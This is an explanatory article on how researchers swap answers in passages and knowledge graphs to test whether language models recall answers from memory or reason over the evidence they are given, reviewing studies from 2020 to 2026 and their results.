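# Swapping evidence to test whether a language model recalls or reasons in question answering

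## What is the difference between recalling an answer and reasoning over evidence?

Question answering is the task of answering questions asked in ordinary language. A large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, can attempt this from the question alone because training stores many facts in its weights, called its parametric knowledge. Most practical systems also include a retrieval step, which searches a document collection or database for relevant material and adds it to the model's input as supplied evidence.

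Evidence comes as passages of text or as facts from a knowledge graph. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) defines a knowledge graph as a set of triples (e, r, e′), in which relation r holds between entities e and e′. Wikidata, the open database run alongside Wikipedia, is a common source. The system has to write the triples out as text before giving them to the language model. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) compared seven ways of doing this. The plainest uses strings such as "Sungkyunkwan University location Suwon". A hop is one step along a relation from one entity to another, and a multi-hop question is one whose answer is several hops away.

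A model might be given the question "In which country is the city where Marie Curie was born?" along with the triples (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and (Warsaw, located in, Poland). It can answer Poland by reading both triples and joining them, or by ignoring them and recalling that Curie came from Poland.

### Why accuracy cannot separate the two

Accuracy measures only whether an answer is right, so it can't distinguish recall from reasoning when the model's memory and the evidence agree. They often agree, because the well-known entities that fill question sets also fill the training text. *IRB* (2026) sorts questions into four cases. A question is "redundant" if the model already knows the answer and retrieval also found the right material. In the "resilience" case only the model's memory is right, in the "augmentation" case only the retrieved material is, and in the "hopeless" case neither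 is. A correct answer suggests that the model used the evidence in the augmentation case and its memory in the resilience case, but in the redundant case it could have used either.

Language models can answer many questions from memory alone. In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on WebQSP, a set of questions written for the knowledge graph Freebase. Without access to the graph, the model reached an F1 of 47.7 out of 100. (F1 balances the share of the model's answers that are right against the share of the right answers that it gave.) Multi-hop questions over text are harder to answer from memory, but in *Hi-Q* (2026), a model without documents still matched the reference answer exactly on 29.4% of HotpotQA, 23.1% of 2Wiki and 13.1% of MuSiQue, three standard collections.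 Stronger models answer more from memory, so recall becomes harder to rule out as models improve.

Canedo shows that when models receive useless evidence, practically all of their score comes from memory. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received triples belonging to a different question, with a prompt that invited them to add what they knew. F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.551 on questions that a model could already answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest.

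The obvious way to check whether a model can recall an answer is a no-context probe, which asks the question without any evidence. But a model may score low because it followed an instruction not to use its own knowledge, even if it knew the answer. With no facts in the prompt, Canedo's models scored 0.299 when free to use their own knowledge and 0.035 when the prompt told them to use only the provided facts.

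Recall and reasoning can also overlap, because a model can reason over facts it has recalled. Asked for the country where Marie Curie was born, a model might recall that she was born in Warsaw, then that Warsaw is in Poland. Or it might have met the phrase "Polish-born physicist" so often that it recalls Poland directly, without going through Warsaw. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models combine recalled facts, using only chains of Wikidata facts in which the model could state every link correctly when asked. With reasoning switched off, so that the model answers at once without writing out steps, three large models joined two remembered facts only 37–64% of the time, compared with 100% when the prompt stated the two facts under invented names. The study also excluded any chain in which Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in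 the chain, since the model could use a direct link to skip the middle. Curie and Poland should raise the same concern.

Recall can also depend on reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) tested the same models on questions without evidence, with reasoning off and on, and concludes in its title that reasoning "unlocks" parametric knowledge. So it is safer to ask where the facts came from, and whether the model combined them, than to sort answers into recalled and reasoned.

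### Two meanings of "joint reasoning"

The phrase "joint reasoning" has encouraged the hope that a system's design could settle whether it recalls or reasons. Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021) used the phrase in *QA-GNN* for an architecture that answers multiple-choice questions with a language model and a knowledge graph. For each candidate answer, the system extracts the entities that the question and candidate mention, along with others on short paths between them. It then adds one node, z, to represent the question and candidate together, and links z to the entities they mention. The researchers called the result the working graph.

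The language model scores each entity's relevance to the question. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, then runs over the working graph for five rounds. In each round a node t updates its vector h by adding a function of the weighted messages m from its neighbours (and from itself):

h_t(new) = h_t(old) + f( Σ_s α_st · m_st )

The weights α depend on the types of the nodes, the relation between them and the relevance scores. Because z is one of the nodes, the representations of the question and the graph affect each other. Finally, a small network computes the candidate's score from the language model's vector, z's vector and a summary of the graph.

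On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, QA-GNN scored 73.4%, compared with 68.7% for the language model alone, a good result by the standards of 2021. Cutting the links between the question node z and the graph lowered accuracy on the development questions from 76.5% to 74.8%. In *JointLK*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2021) criticized QA-GNN for compressing the whole question into a single node. Their system lets every word of the question exchange information with every entity over several layers, and it scored 74.4%.

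In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analyzed QA-GNN and two older systems of the same kind, KagNet and MHGRN. They could remove the vectors describing the entities in QA-GNN without losing accuracy. They then replaced its graph network with one that carries a single number per node and edge, in effect counting connections. This network has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with QA-GNN's 2.8 million, and scored 74.5%. A simpler version, which counts the kinds of edges and feeds the counts to a small network, scored 73.6–74.1%. Counting therefore matched QA-GNN's much larger graph network, though the ranking of the models means little because differences of a point are within the variation between training runs.

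QA-GNN's links between the question and the graph did help on questions containing a negation. Accuracy was 54.2% without a graph, 55.1% with the graph but no links, and 58.8% with the full system. But the counter shows that we can't assume an answer came from combining two sources just because the architecture lets them interact.

In its other, behavioural sense, joint reasoning means combining sources to reach an answer that no single source gives. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The prompt states that Z-man was born on earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet where he was born. The model has to take Z-man's birthplace from the prompt and the planet's shape from memory. From here on, joint reasoning has this behavioural sense. Joining two triples from the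 prompt is multi-hop reasoning but not joint reasoning, because both triples come from a single source.

### Four swaps of the Marie Curie question

A tester can see whether a model is recalling or reasoning by making the evidence contradict what the model remembers. Longpre and colleagues did this in 2021 by replacing the answer inside a text passage, and later researchers have altered knowledge graphs in a similar way. A question whose evidence has been changed like this is called a swapped item. The original answer is the one that was correct before the change, in this case Poland, and the substitute answer is the one the altered evidence supports.

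Four changes to the example show how much depends on what the tester alters:

- **Chile.** The birth triple stays, and the other becomes (Warsaw, located in, Chile).
- **Lisbon, country supplied.** The triples become (Marie Curie, born in, Lisbon) and (Lisbon, located in, Portugal).
- **Lisbon, country withheld.** The prompt contains only (Marie Curie, born in, Lisbon).
- **Candidate list.** The original triples stay, but the question now has a list of options, in which Chile has taken Poland's place beside France, Germany and "none of these".

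| Swap | If the model answers Poland | If it gives the answer that the altered item supports | If it answers something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | It recalled the answer, or took Warsaw from the prompt and its country from memory, or rejected the triple as false | Chile: the evidence drove the answer, by a two-hop chain or by copying | Warsaw: it stopped one hop short. France: a loose association with Curie. "Unknown": perhaps it noticed the contradiction |
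| Lisbon, country supplied | It recalled the answer, or rejected the birthplace | Portugal: a two-hop chain, copying, or the birthplace triple plus memory | Lisbon: one hop short. France or "unknown": as above |
| Lisbon, country withheld | It recalled the answer, or rejected the birthplace | Portugal: joint reasoning, if it knows where Lisbon is | Lisbon: one hop short. "Unknown": it kept to the prompt, or lacks the fact. Another country: a guess or a wrong stored fact |
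| Candidate list | It ignored the list | "None of these": it checked its answer against the options | France: the nearest association left. Chile: a guess, or a memory of the slot where the right option used to stand. Germany: probably a guess |

The Chile swap may not test two-hop reasoning, because Chile is the only country in the prompt and a model can get full marks by copying it. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found a similar shortcut in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* They used questions such as which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. Answering correctly requires "contextual override" (setting aside the stored fact about Paris) and "selective retrieval" (still remembering that the tower is in Paris). They trained small models from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph, then fine-tuned them on such questions. Early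 in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This gave high accuracy when the premise changed the second hop, because the repeated entity is always the answer in those cases.

Changing the birthplace to Lisbon alters the first hop instead, and the correct answer becomes Portugal, so repeating "Lisbon" is wrong. If the prompt also names Portugal, the model can still copy the answer. Leaving it out is a stricter test, because the model can neither copy the word from the prompt nor recall a link between Curie and Portugal. The model could still find the only city in the prompt and name its country, without recognizing that the triple is about a birth. Adding (Marie Curie, worked in, Paris) would expose some uses of this shortcut.

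Withholding the country also makes an answer of "unknown" hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues first checked that each model could state a fact from memory, then asked questions that required combining it with a new fact in the prompt. On a set of questions about invented organisms, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 60% of the time, although the instructions told it to combine the given information with its own knowledge. When the prompt included both facts, it chose "unknown" 8% of the time. These models are from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a model can state a fact when asked directly and still not use it when the prompt contains other information.

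If the tester changes only the candidate list, leaving out Poland, the evidence and the model's memory both still support Poland, so "none of these" is correct whether the model reasons or recalls. If the tester also changes the triple to place Warsaw in Chile, the evidence supports Chile, but memory still leads to "none of these". Without the "none of these" option, a model that recalls Poland has no matching choice and may pick Chile by default.

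### Three questions that the tests often merge

A score on swapped items combines at least three separate questions, though people tend to read it as a single measure of whether the model reasons.

Comparing a model's answers before and after a swap tests whether they depend on the evidence. If the answer changes from Poland to Chile when only one triple changes, that triple made the difference. However, an answer should not depend on irrelevant evidence. Yamin and colleagues include premises that have no bearing on the question, such as moving New York to Canada before asking which country the Eiffel Tower is in, where the answer should stay France. They name two opposite failures, context-ignoring and context-overfitting, and a test that rewards only changed answers will miss context-overfitting. A fall in accuracy on swapped items also does not establish that the model had been recalling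 answers, because familiar names might make reasoning easier. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, separate this possibility from skipping the reasoning altogether.

Showing that a model combined several facts requires items where no single fact and no copied word yields the answer. An answer that changes with the evidence is not enough, because the model may have copied it from the prompt, as in the Chile example. A model whose answer does not follow the swap may still have combined facts. If it takes Warsaw from the prompt and Warsaw's country from memory, it uses two sources and still answers Poland.

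Whether a model should have believed the evidence depends on what the person asking wanted, so counting answers can't settle it. If someone asks where Curie's birthplace is and a corrupted database entry points to Chile, Poland is the more helpful answer, unless they told the model to use only the facts provided. Yamin and colleagues' Paris question avoids this problem by using "if", because a model can suppose something without believing it. But many tests state the false fact as true, so the model has to guess whether to answer from the evidence or correct it. A sensible response can then score badly. When Canedo gave models another question's triples and told them to use nothing else, F1 fell to 0.005. Canedo attributes the score to models declining to answer, which is what the instruction called for.

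## How is the answer in a passage swapped, and what did the first tests find?

Most tests that swap the answer in a passage follow a method from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They studied systems in which a retriever finds a passage and a language model, called the reader, answers from it. They wanted to know what the reader does in a knowledge conflict, when the passage contradicts something the reader learned in training.

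### From an original question to a swapped one

The method starts with an ordinary question set, in which each item has a question q, an answer a and a passage c that contains the answer. It maps (q, a, c) to (q, a′, c′). The question stays the same, a′ is the substitute answer, and c′ is the passage with a′ in place of a. Software does this in four steps:

1. A named-entity recognizer, a program that finds names, dates and quantities in text, checks whether the answer is a person, a date, a number, an organization or a location. Questions with any other kind of answer drop out.
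2. An entity linker matches the answer to its entry in Wikidata, which gives access to the entity's other names and to a measure of its popularity (monthly views of its Wikipedia page).
3. The program picks a replacement according to one of the policies below.
4. It replaces every mention of the original answer in the passage and records the replacement as the new correct answer.

One question, "Who did US fight in world war 1?", comes with a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The swapped passage replaces Germany with Taiwan, but the model still answered Germany.

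The program has to replace every mention of the answer. Otherwise, a model could read a leftover "Germany" in the passage, and the tester would think the model had recalled it. The first step also limits the method, because the answers to some questions, such as yes/no questions, contain no name to replace.

Longpre and colleagues defined four policies for choosing the replacement and illustrated them with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose original answer is Saint Peter.

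| Policy | Where the replacement comes from | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus substitution | A random answer of the same type from the same question set | Mary Quant | Whether the reader follows a passage that contradicts its memory |
| Type swap | A random answer of a different type from the same question set | The United Nations | What it does with obvious nonsense |
| Popularity substitution | A Wikidata entity of the same type, within a chosen range of page views | John Wayne | Whether the fame of the new answer matters |
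| Alias substitution | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | Whether an edit upsets the reader even without a conflict |

The main results come from corpus substitution, which later researchers mostly copied. The other three policies help separate the effect of the conflict from side effects of the editing.

### The memorization ratio

The reader answers each question twice, once with the original passage and once with the swapped one. Longpre and colleagues throw out the questions that it got wrong the first time. On the rest, they measure the share of swapped items where it gives the original answer (p_o) and the share where it gives the substitute answer (p_s). The memorization ratio is

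M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The ratio is 0% if the reader never gave the original answer after the swap, and 100% if it never gave the substitute. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) reports that, for one set of questions in the 2021 test, 17% of answers were the original and 47% were the substitute. The ratio is therefore 17 / (17 + 47), or 27%. It excludes the remaining 36% of answers, which were neither.

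The test should count only questions that the reader answered correctly before the swap. If a reader can't find Germany in the intact passage, its failure to find Taiwan in the altered one isn't evidence that it relied on memory, because it may not have understood the question.

This filter doesn't show that the reader had stored the answer, since it may have read it in the intact passage. If so, the reader has no stored answer that conflicts with the swapped passage, and the item makes it seem more willing to follow evidence. A no-context probe would identify these cases. Longpre and colleagues instead compared questions the reader had seen in training, where it had every chance to store the answer, with questions it hadn't seen.

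### How the first readers behaved

The main reader was T5, a Google model that takes in text and generates text. Longpre and colleagues trained one version on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. In training, each question came with the top passage from a retriever. In the test, the reader got either the passage known to contain the answer or its swapped version.

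The Natural Questions reader rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, although it had answered every one of these questions correctly before the swap. It went back to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the NewsQA reader did so in up to 75%. The rest of the answers were something else. Longpre and colleagues looked at 40 of these by hand, and in nearly half the reader had made up an answer that was not in the passage. Told by an altered passage that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". (It means "the crazy chicken".)

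The memorization ratio depended heavily on whether the answer had been used in training. The Natural Questions reader had a ratio of 29.5% on its own training questions. On development questions, which were not used in training, the ratio was 27.1% if the answer had also been the answer to some training question and 1.5% if it had not. The test therefore probably detected mostly memory of the question set, rather than a general preference for world knowledge over evidence. The unfamiliar answers may also have been more obscure, in which case T5 had less to remember about them.

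#### Model size

The ratio rose steeply with model size. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to 50% or more for the largest, with no sign of levelling off. It also rose for the largest models on questions with unfamiliar answers. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, also found that larger models ignored contradicting passages more often. Their tests included PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters.

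Larger models may give the memorized answer more often because they favor memory over the passage, or because they have memorized more answers. A small model that never memorized an answer can't give it, so it appears to follow the passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) checked what models could answer before introducing a conflict, and found clear cases of the second kind. On questions about who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the memorized answer under conflict, but several couldn't name a single author correctly without the conflict either. The filter in the 2021 test can't separate these two effects, so its size curve probably reflects both.

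#### Retrieval quality in training

To see whether bad retrieval teaches a reader to ignore passages, Longpre and colleagues trained readers on lower-ranked search results instead of the top one. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the memorization ratio. This makes sense because if the passage doesn't mention Germany and the training target is still "Germany", the reader can only get it right by memorizing the answer. Readers trained on passages that always contained the answer memorized much less.

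Chen and colleagues then tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based reader that can read up to 100 passages at once, and replaced the answer in every passage. On Natural Questions, the ratio was 14.1% for a reader trained and tested with one passage per question and 3.6% for a reader trained and tested with 100. On TriviaQA, the corresponding ratios were 34.8% and 8.5%.

A reader trained with 100 passages but tested with one had a ratio of only 1.5% on Natural Questions, so the amount of evidence in the test was not the cause. The difference came from training, where a set of 100 passages contained the answer for 89% of questions and a single passage for 49%. A large part of the memorization found in 2021 therefore came from training with a single passage, which Chen and colleagues considered impractical because the best systems of the time already read many.

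#### Extractive readers

An extractive reader can answer only by selecting a stretch of the passage. Longpre and colleagues tested one built on RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook. Its memorization ratio was close to zero because the original answer was no longer in the passage. But the reader still selected the wrong stretch in at least 15% of the swapped items, and in 27% when it was trained on Natural Questions and tested on NewsQA. It had selected the right stretch in all of these passages before the swap. A reader can therefore do worse on swapped items even when it cannot give a remembered answer.

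### Training on swapped passages

As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added swapped items to the training data in their 2021 paper. Wherever a retrieved training passage contained the answer, they added a copy with a different entity of the same type in its place and trained the reader model to give the new answer. These copies amounted to about a quarter of the original training set. The table shows the results, with exact match (the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer) measured on the unaltered questions.

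| Questions | Memorization ratio, before → after | Exact match, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| Natural Questions, development, answer seen in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, development, answer not seen in training | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The exact-match scores are better evidence than the fall in the ratio that the reader had learned to read more carefully. The reader had been trained on the same kind of swap that the test uses, which could explain the lower ratio, but accepting strange names does not raise exact-match scores. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points on questions with unseen answers and by 4.4 on NewsQA, where memorized answers were least likely to help. It fell by 6.0 points on the training questions, presumably because the reader was no longer giving memorized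 answers.

This training also has a drawback that the scores don't measure. The model learns to repeat the information in a passage even if it is false, and it isn't trained to detect the error.

### DisentQA: one answer from the passage and one from memory

*DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned T5 to report its stored knowledge separately instead of suppressing it. The model gives two answers in one output, a "contextual" answer based on the passage and a "parametric" answer based on what the model has stored. A user could then see whether the two agree.

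The training data contained up to four versions of each question from Natural Questions, with the original passage, a passage altered by corpus substitution, an unrelated random passage, or no passage. The parametric answer was always the original one. The contextual answer was the one given in the passage, or "unanswerable" if the passage was random or missing. The question in the example below is which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The last column gives the accuracy of the parametric answer over the whole test, for the 11-billion-parameter model trained on all four versions.

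| Passage | Contextual answer in training | Parametric answer in training | Accuracy of parametric answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ukraine | Ukraine | 74.9% |
| Swapped | Brazil | Ukraine | 44.7% |
| Random | Unanswerable | Ukraine | 30.2% |
| None | Unanswerable | Ukraine | 31.1% |

The two-answer model gave the substitute answer on 84.9% of swapped items, compared with 66.8% for a standard T5 reader. Accuracy with the original passages was nearly the same (78.1% and 79.3%, respectively). Most of the improvement came from the training data. A model trained on the same four versions but asked for only one answer scored 85.0% on the swapped items, so asking for a second answer did no harm but added no robustness.

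Training on some kinds of passage improved how the model handled others. The two-answer model recognized a random passage as useless only 35.6% of the time when trained without swapped passages, and 99.5% of the time when trained with them. When trained without the random and missing passages, it gave the same answer twice on 92.5% of swapped items, so the "parametric" answer was mostly a copy of the other one. Training on all four versions reduced this to 18.5%.

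#### The parametric answer still depends on the passage

The accuracy of the second answer ranges from 30% to 75% across the rows of the table, but it would be the same in every row if that answer came from memory alone. In training examples with the original passage, the two answers were always identical, so the model could get full marks by repeating the contextual answer, which explains the high score with that passage.

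The 44.7% with swapped passages is more surprising, because the correct parametric answer is no longer in the text. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the model learned to use the altered passage for hints. One such passage credits John Locke with the *Pietà*, the *David* and the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel. The model gave John Locke as its contextual answer and Michelangelo as its parametric answer. The rest of the passage is about Michelangelo, so it would have been a good reminder. The model is recalling the answer with help from the evidence, so a no-context probe would underestimate this kind of recall.

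The model sometimes gave the substitute answer as its parametric answer, the one meant to come from memory. After a swap made Robert Remak the founder of psychoanalysis instead of Sigmund Freud, the model gave Remak as both its parametric answer and its answer from the passage. It also made the reverse error, giving Johnny Depp as both answers when a table listed Ben Savage as the star of *Pirates of the Caribbean*.

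The "parametric" answer also may not reflect much of what T5 learned before this training. With no passage, accuracy was 31.1% overall but 7.4% on questions whose answers did not occur in the training set. Neeman and colleagues conclude that the models tend strongly to repeat answers from fine-tuning. Their labels may encourage this, because the training target was the correct answer whether or not the model had ever known it. Li and colleagues, working independently at the same time, trained the model differently. When a passage was irrelevant or missing, the target was whatever answer the model had given without evidence before fine-tuning, right or wrong. This target seems closer to what "parametric knowledge" is supposed to mean.

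### What later tests confirmed and overturned

The readers of 2021 and 2022 learned question answering from thousands of training examples, while current models follow instructions in a prompt. The general claim that models cling to their memory has not held up well for current models, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) were among the first to show in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. To fix the weakness in the earlier filter, they asked each model a question without evidence and had it write out the background to its answer. They then kept only the questions where the model gave the same answer after seeing its own text as evidence.

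When Xie and colleagues replaced the answer in that text with another entity, models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 often kept their original answer, as Longpre and colleagues would have predicted. Larger models in the same family again did so more often. But when ChatGPT wrote a new, coherent passage supporting the substitute answer, the models nearly always switched to that answer. When the models were given two such passages and none supporting the original answer, the memorization ratio on questions about Wikidata facts was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

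The ratio went back up when the evidence was mixed, to 65.4% for GPT-4 with one passage supporting each answer. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that older reader models tended to give the answer that matched their memory when passages disagreed. So memory still affects these models' answers, mostly when something in the prompt supports it.

More recent models almost always follow a lone piece of evidence. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without that sentence, the models could answer only about half of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct memory to override. But they gave the false answer about as often for the most popular subjects, which they were most likely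 to know.

Passages edited in the 2021 style get a less extreme response, at least from smaller models. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B assigned a higher probability to the substitute answer than to the original on 88% of items from NQ-Swap, a collection of Natural Questions passages with swapped answers. Because the test compared only these two answers, there was no "other" category, and the 88% corresponds to a memorization ratio of 12%.

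A later study also found an effect of model size, but a weaker one. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models with prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect ordering by size), but the strength of the trend varied a lot between model families.

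The prompt's wording could matter far more than the model's size. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital when the prompt ended in a plain question, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". "Of course" hints that the answer is common knowledge, so the model may be responding sensibly. Still, a model's memorization ratio depends on the prompt used to measure it.

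Explicit instructions have an equally large effect. Jeripity Venkata also told models to answer from their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The share of false answers fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5 and 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though DeepSeek V3 still gave them 70.8% of the time. This looks like the separation DisentQA was designed to produce, achieved with a prompt instead of special training.

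Telling a model to ignore the passage doesn't work reliably, however. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 whole passages and told it to rely only on what it knew. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its stored answer, 33.7% when the passage made a plausible case for a different one, and 71.8% when the passage was implausible. The questions came from collections where more than one answer is defensible, which may explain why GPT-5.2 followed the passage so much more often than GPT-5.5 did when given one false sentence and a warning. Even so, the results show that a passage can influence "parametric" answers in a much stronger model than T5, where Neeman and colleagues found the same effect.

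Current models also don't usually mention both answers. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models multiple-choice questions with a passage supporting a wrong option. All five had repeatedly answered each question correctly without the passage. The models had to justify their choice in a few sentences, and only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models noted it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification a user would see, so their reasoning sometimes included both answers when the justification gave only one.

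## What happens when the facts in a knowledge graph are swapped?

The obvious thing to swap in a passage is the answer, but in a knowledge graph a tester can also change the relations or which entities are connected. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) made such changes on a large scale to test whether systems that combine a language model with a knowledge graph depend on the graph's facts.

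The researchers used two systems of the same kind as QA-GNN: MHGRN and a relation network (RN), which pools the paths between the entities in the question and those in a candidate answer. The graph was ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts such as (child, at location, classroom). They trained each system with the intact graph, froze its weights, altered every edge in the graph and tested the system again. Freezing the weights kept the system from learning to work around the changes.

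There were five kinds of damage:

- Relation swapping picks two edges at random and exchanges their relations.
- Relation replacement gives an edge the relation that a scoring model finds least plausible for it.
- Edge rewiring connects an entity to another one that it had no link to before.
- Edge deletion removes all but 10 edges from the whole graph.
- Learned replacement also picks implausible relations, but a program chooses them by trial and error and earns a reward when the frozen system still answers correctly.

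The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The first row is for a language model trained without a graph. For the last row, Raman and colleagues kept the graph unchanged but set the vector that summarizes it to zeros.

| Graph in the test | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
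| No graph | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relation swapping | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relation replacement | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edge rewiring | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Edge deletion | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Learned replacement | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |
| Zeros for the graph vector | 53.10 | 53.99 | 64.80 | 66.40 |

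On CommonsenseQA, relation swapping lowered RN's score by 3.45 points, almost all of the 3.46 points that the graph had added. Relation swapping leaves every connection in place, so RN must have been using the relation labels. The simple perturbations are therefore evidence that the system used the graph.

Learned replacement kept about half of the benefit. The program found labels that make little sense to a person but still push the frozen system towards the right answers. So a benefit from a graph doesn't prove that the system is reading meaningful facts. But the program was searching for such a graph, so its success doesn't show that the system ignored the meaning of the original one.

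OpenBookQA supports a different conclusion. The graph added 4.8 points to RN's accuracy, and deleting all but 10 of the graph's edges did not lower that accuracy. Practically no question had any facts left to go with it, so the benefit can't have come from reading facts during the test. It more likely came from training, where the presence of a graph changed what the rest of the system learned. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since RN kept more than half of its advantage when it received zeros in place of the graph. The other two points may be missing because the system was never trained on a vector of zeros. The test set has only 500 questions, so the entire benefit is 24 questions, and some of it could be luck.

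The difference probably comes from how the questions were written. The CommonsenseQA questions were written starting from ConceptNet, so the graph usually has a relevant link between a question and its answer. The OpenBookQA questions have no such tie to the graph. Raman and colleagues conclude that graphs can be damaged extensively "with little to no effect on performance", but comparison with the no-graph score shows that this is true of OpenBookQA and not of the simple perturbations on CommonsenseQA.

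Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN had weighted most heavily on questions it answered correctly. On a relevance scale from 0 to 1, the CommonsenseQA paths scored 0.081 with the original graph and 0.115 with the learned replacement. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, but they found few useful paths in either graph. A heavily weighted path is therefore poor evidence of how such a system reached its answer.

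### From damage to a substitute answer

Randomly damaging a graph shows whether accuracy depends on it, but not what the system did instead when accuracy fell, because there is no substitute answer to look for. The same limit applies when language models read triples as text. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024) reports that randomly replacing entities hurt accuracy more than deleting them. This makes sense if a model fills in a missing fact from memory but follows a wrong one, though accuracy alone can't confirm it. ChatGPT's accuracy fell more than that of the smaller Vicuna models, but it also started higher.

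Swapping the answer, as in the tests on text, avoids this problem. In a graph, this means editing every triple that contains the answer. The system then has to find the altered triples before the language model can read them.

### How three systems obtain paths

WebQSP, the Freebase question set introduced earlier, usually comes with a separate subgraph for each question. These subgraphs average about 1,400 entities and 3,900 triples, which is too many to include conveniently in a prompt, so most systems select a few paths that lead from an entity in the question towards an answer. Three systems do this in different ways.

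In Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a fine-tuned language model first uses only the question to plan relation paths, such as "born in, located in" for the Marie Curie question. A search program then starts at Marie Curie and collects every chain in the graph that follows those relations.

In Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR), a program first collects all paths up to two hops from the entity in the question and stores them in a prefix tree, which records the possible continuations of each partial path. A fine-tuned model then writes out complete paths, including entity names, and the tree blocks any continuation that doesn't exist in the graph.

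In Think-on-Graph (ToG), an ordinary language model explores the graph one hop at a time. It picks the most promising relations around the current entity, then the most promising entities they lead to. It then judges whether it has enough information to answer. If it reaches the maximum depth without enough information, it answers from memory.

RoG and GCR both finish by giving the paths and the question to a general-purpose language model, which writes the answer.

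These differences affect which steps a swap can change. RoG's planner doesn't receive the graph's entities as input, so changing Poland to Chile can't alter its relation path. GCR's model writes the entity names itself. It can't write "Poland" once that name is gone from the graph, but it may not choose a path to Chile if it rates the path as unlikely. A model exploring the graph with ToG could reject the path for the same reason.

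### Renaming the answer in WebQSP

Dell'Oro's 2026 master's thesis, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, tested all three systems on altered versions of WebQSP. Removing faulty entries left 1,462 questions. For each question, Dell'Oro replaced the name of every correct answer throughout its subgraph.

Swapping the facts amounts to renaming an entity. If Poland becomes Chile, every triple that mentions Poland changes, including the one about Warsaw, so the original name no longer appears anywhere for the model to copy. Each question has its own subgraph, so a change made for one question can't contradict the facts supplied for another, as it could in a shared graph. But the entity's neighbours stay the same, so a model might still recognize that "Chile" is Poland if its currency is the złoty.

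Dell'Oro made four versions of each item, with increasingly strange names. This scheme and two of the measures the thesis reports, prior bias and context bias, come from ClashEval, an earlier test with text documents. For most questions, a language model invented the first three names. In the example in its instructions, Benjamin Franklin becomes Thomas Washington in the "slight" version, Yi Zhou in the "significant" one and Benjamjam Franklerford in the "comical" one. The "incomprehensible" version replaces the name with a meaningless string of eight characters. Years and numbers, which made up only 43 of the questions, were shifted by fixed amounts. In the thesis's appendix, the prompt for places is the same as the one for people, including the request for a first and last name. Unless this is a copying error, some of the 500 questions about places may have received odd substitutes.

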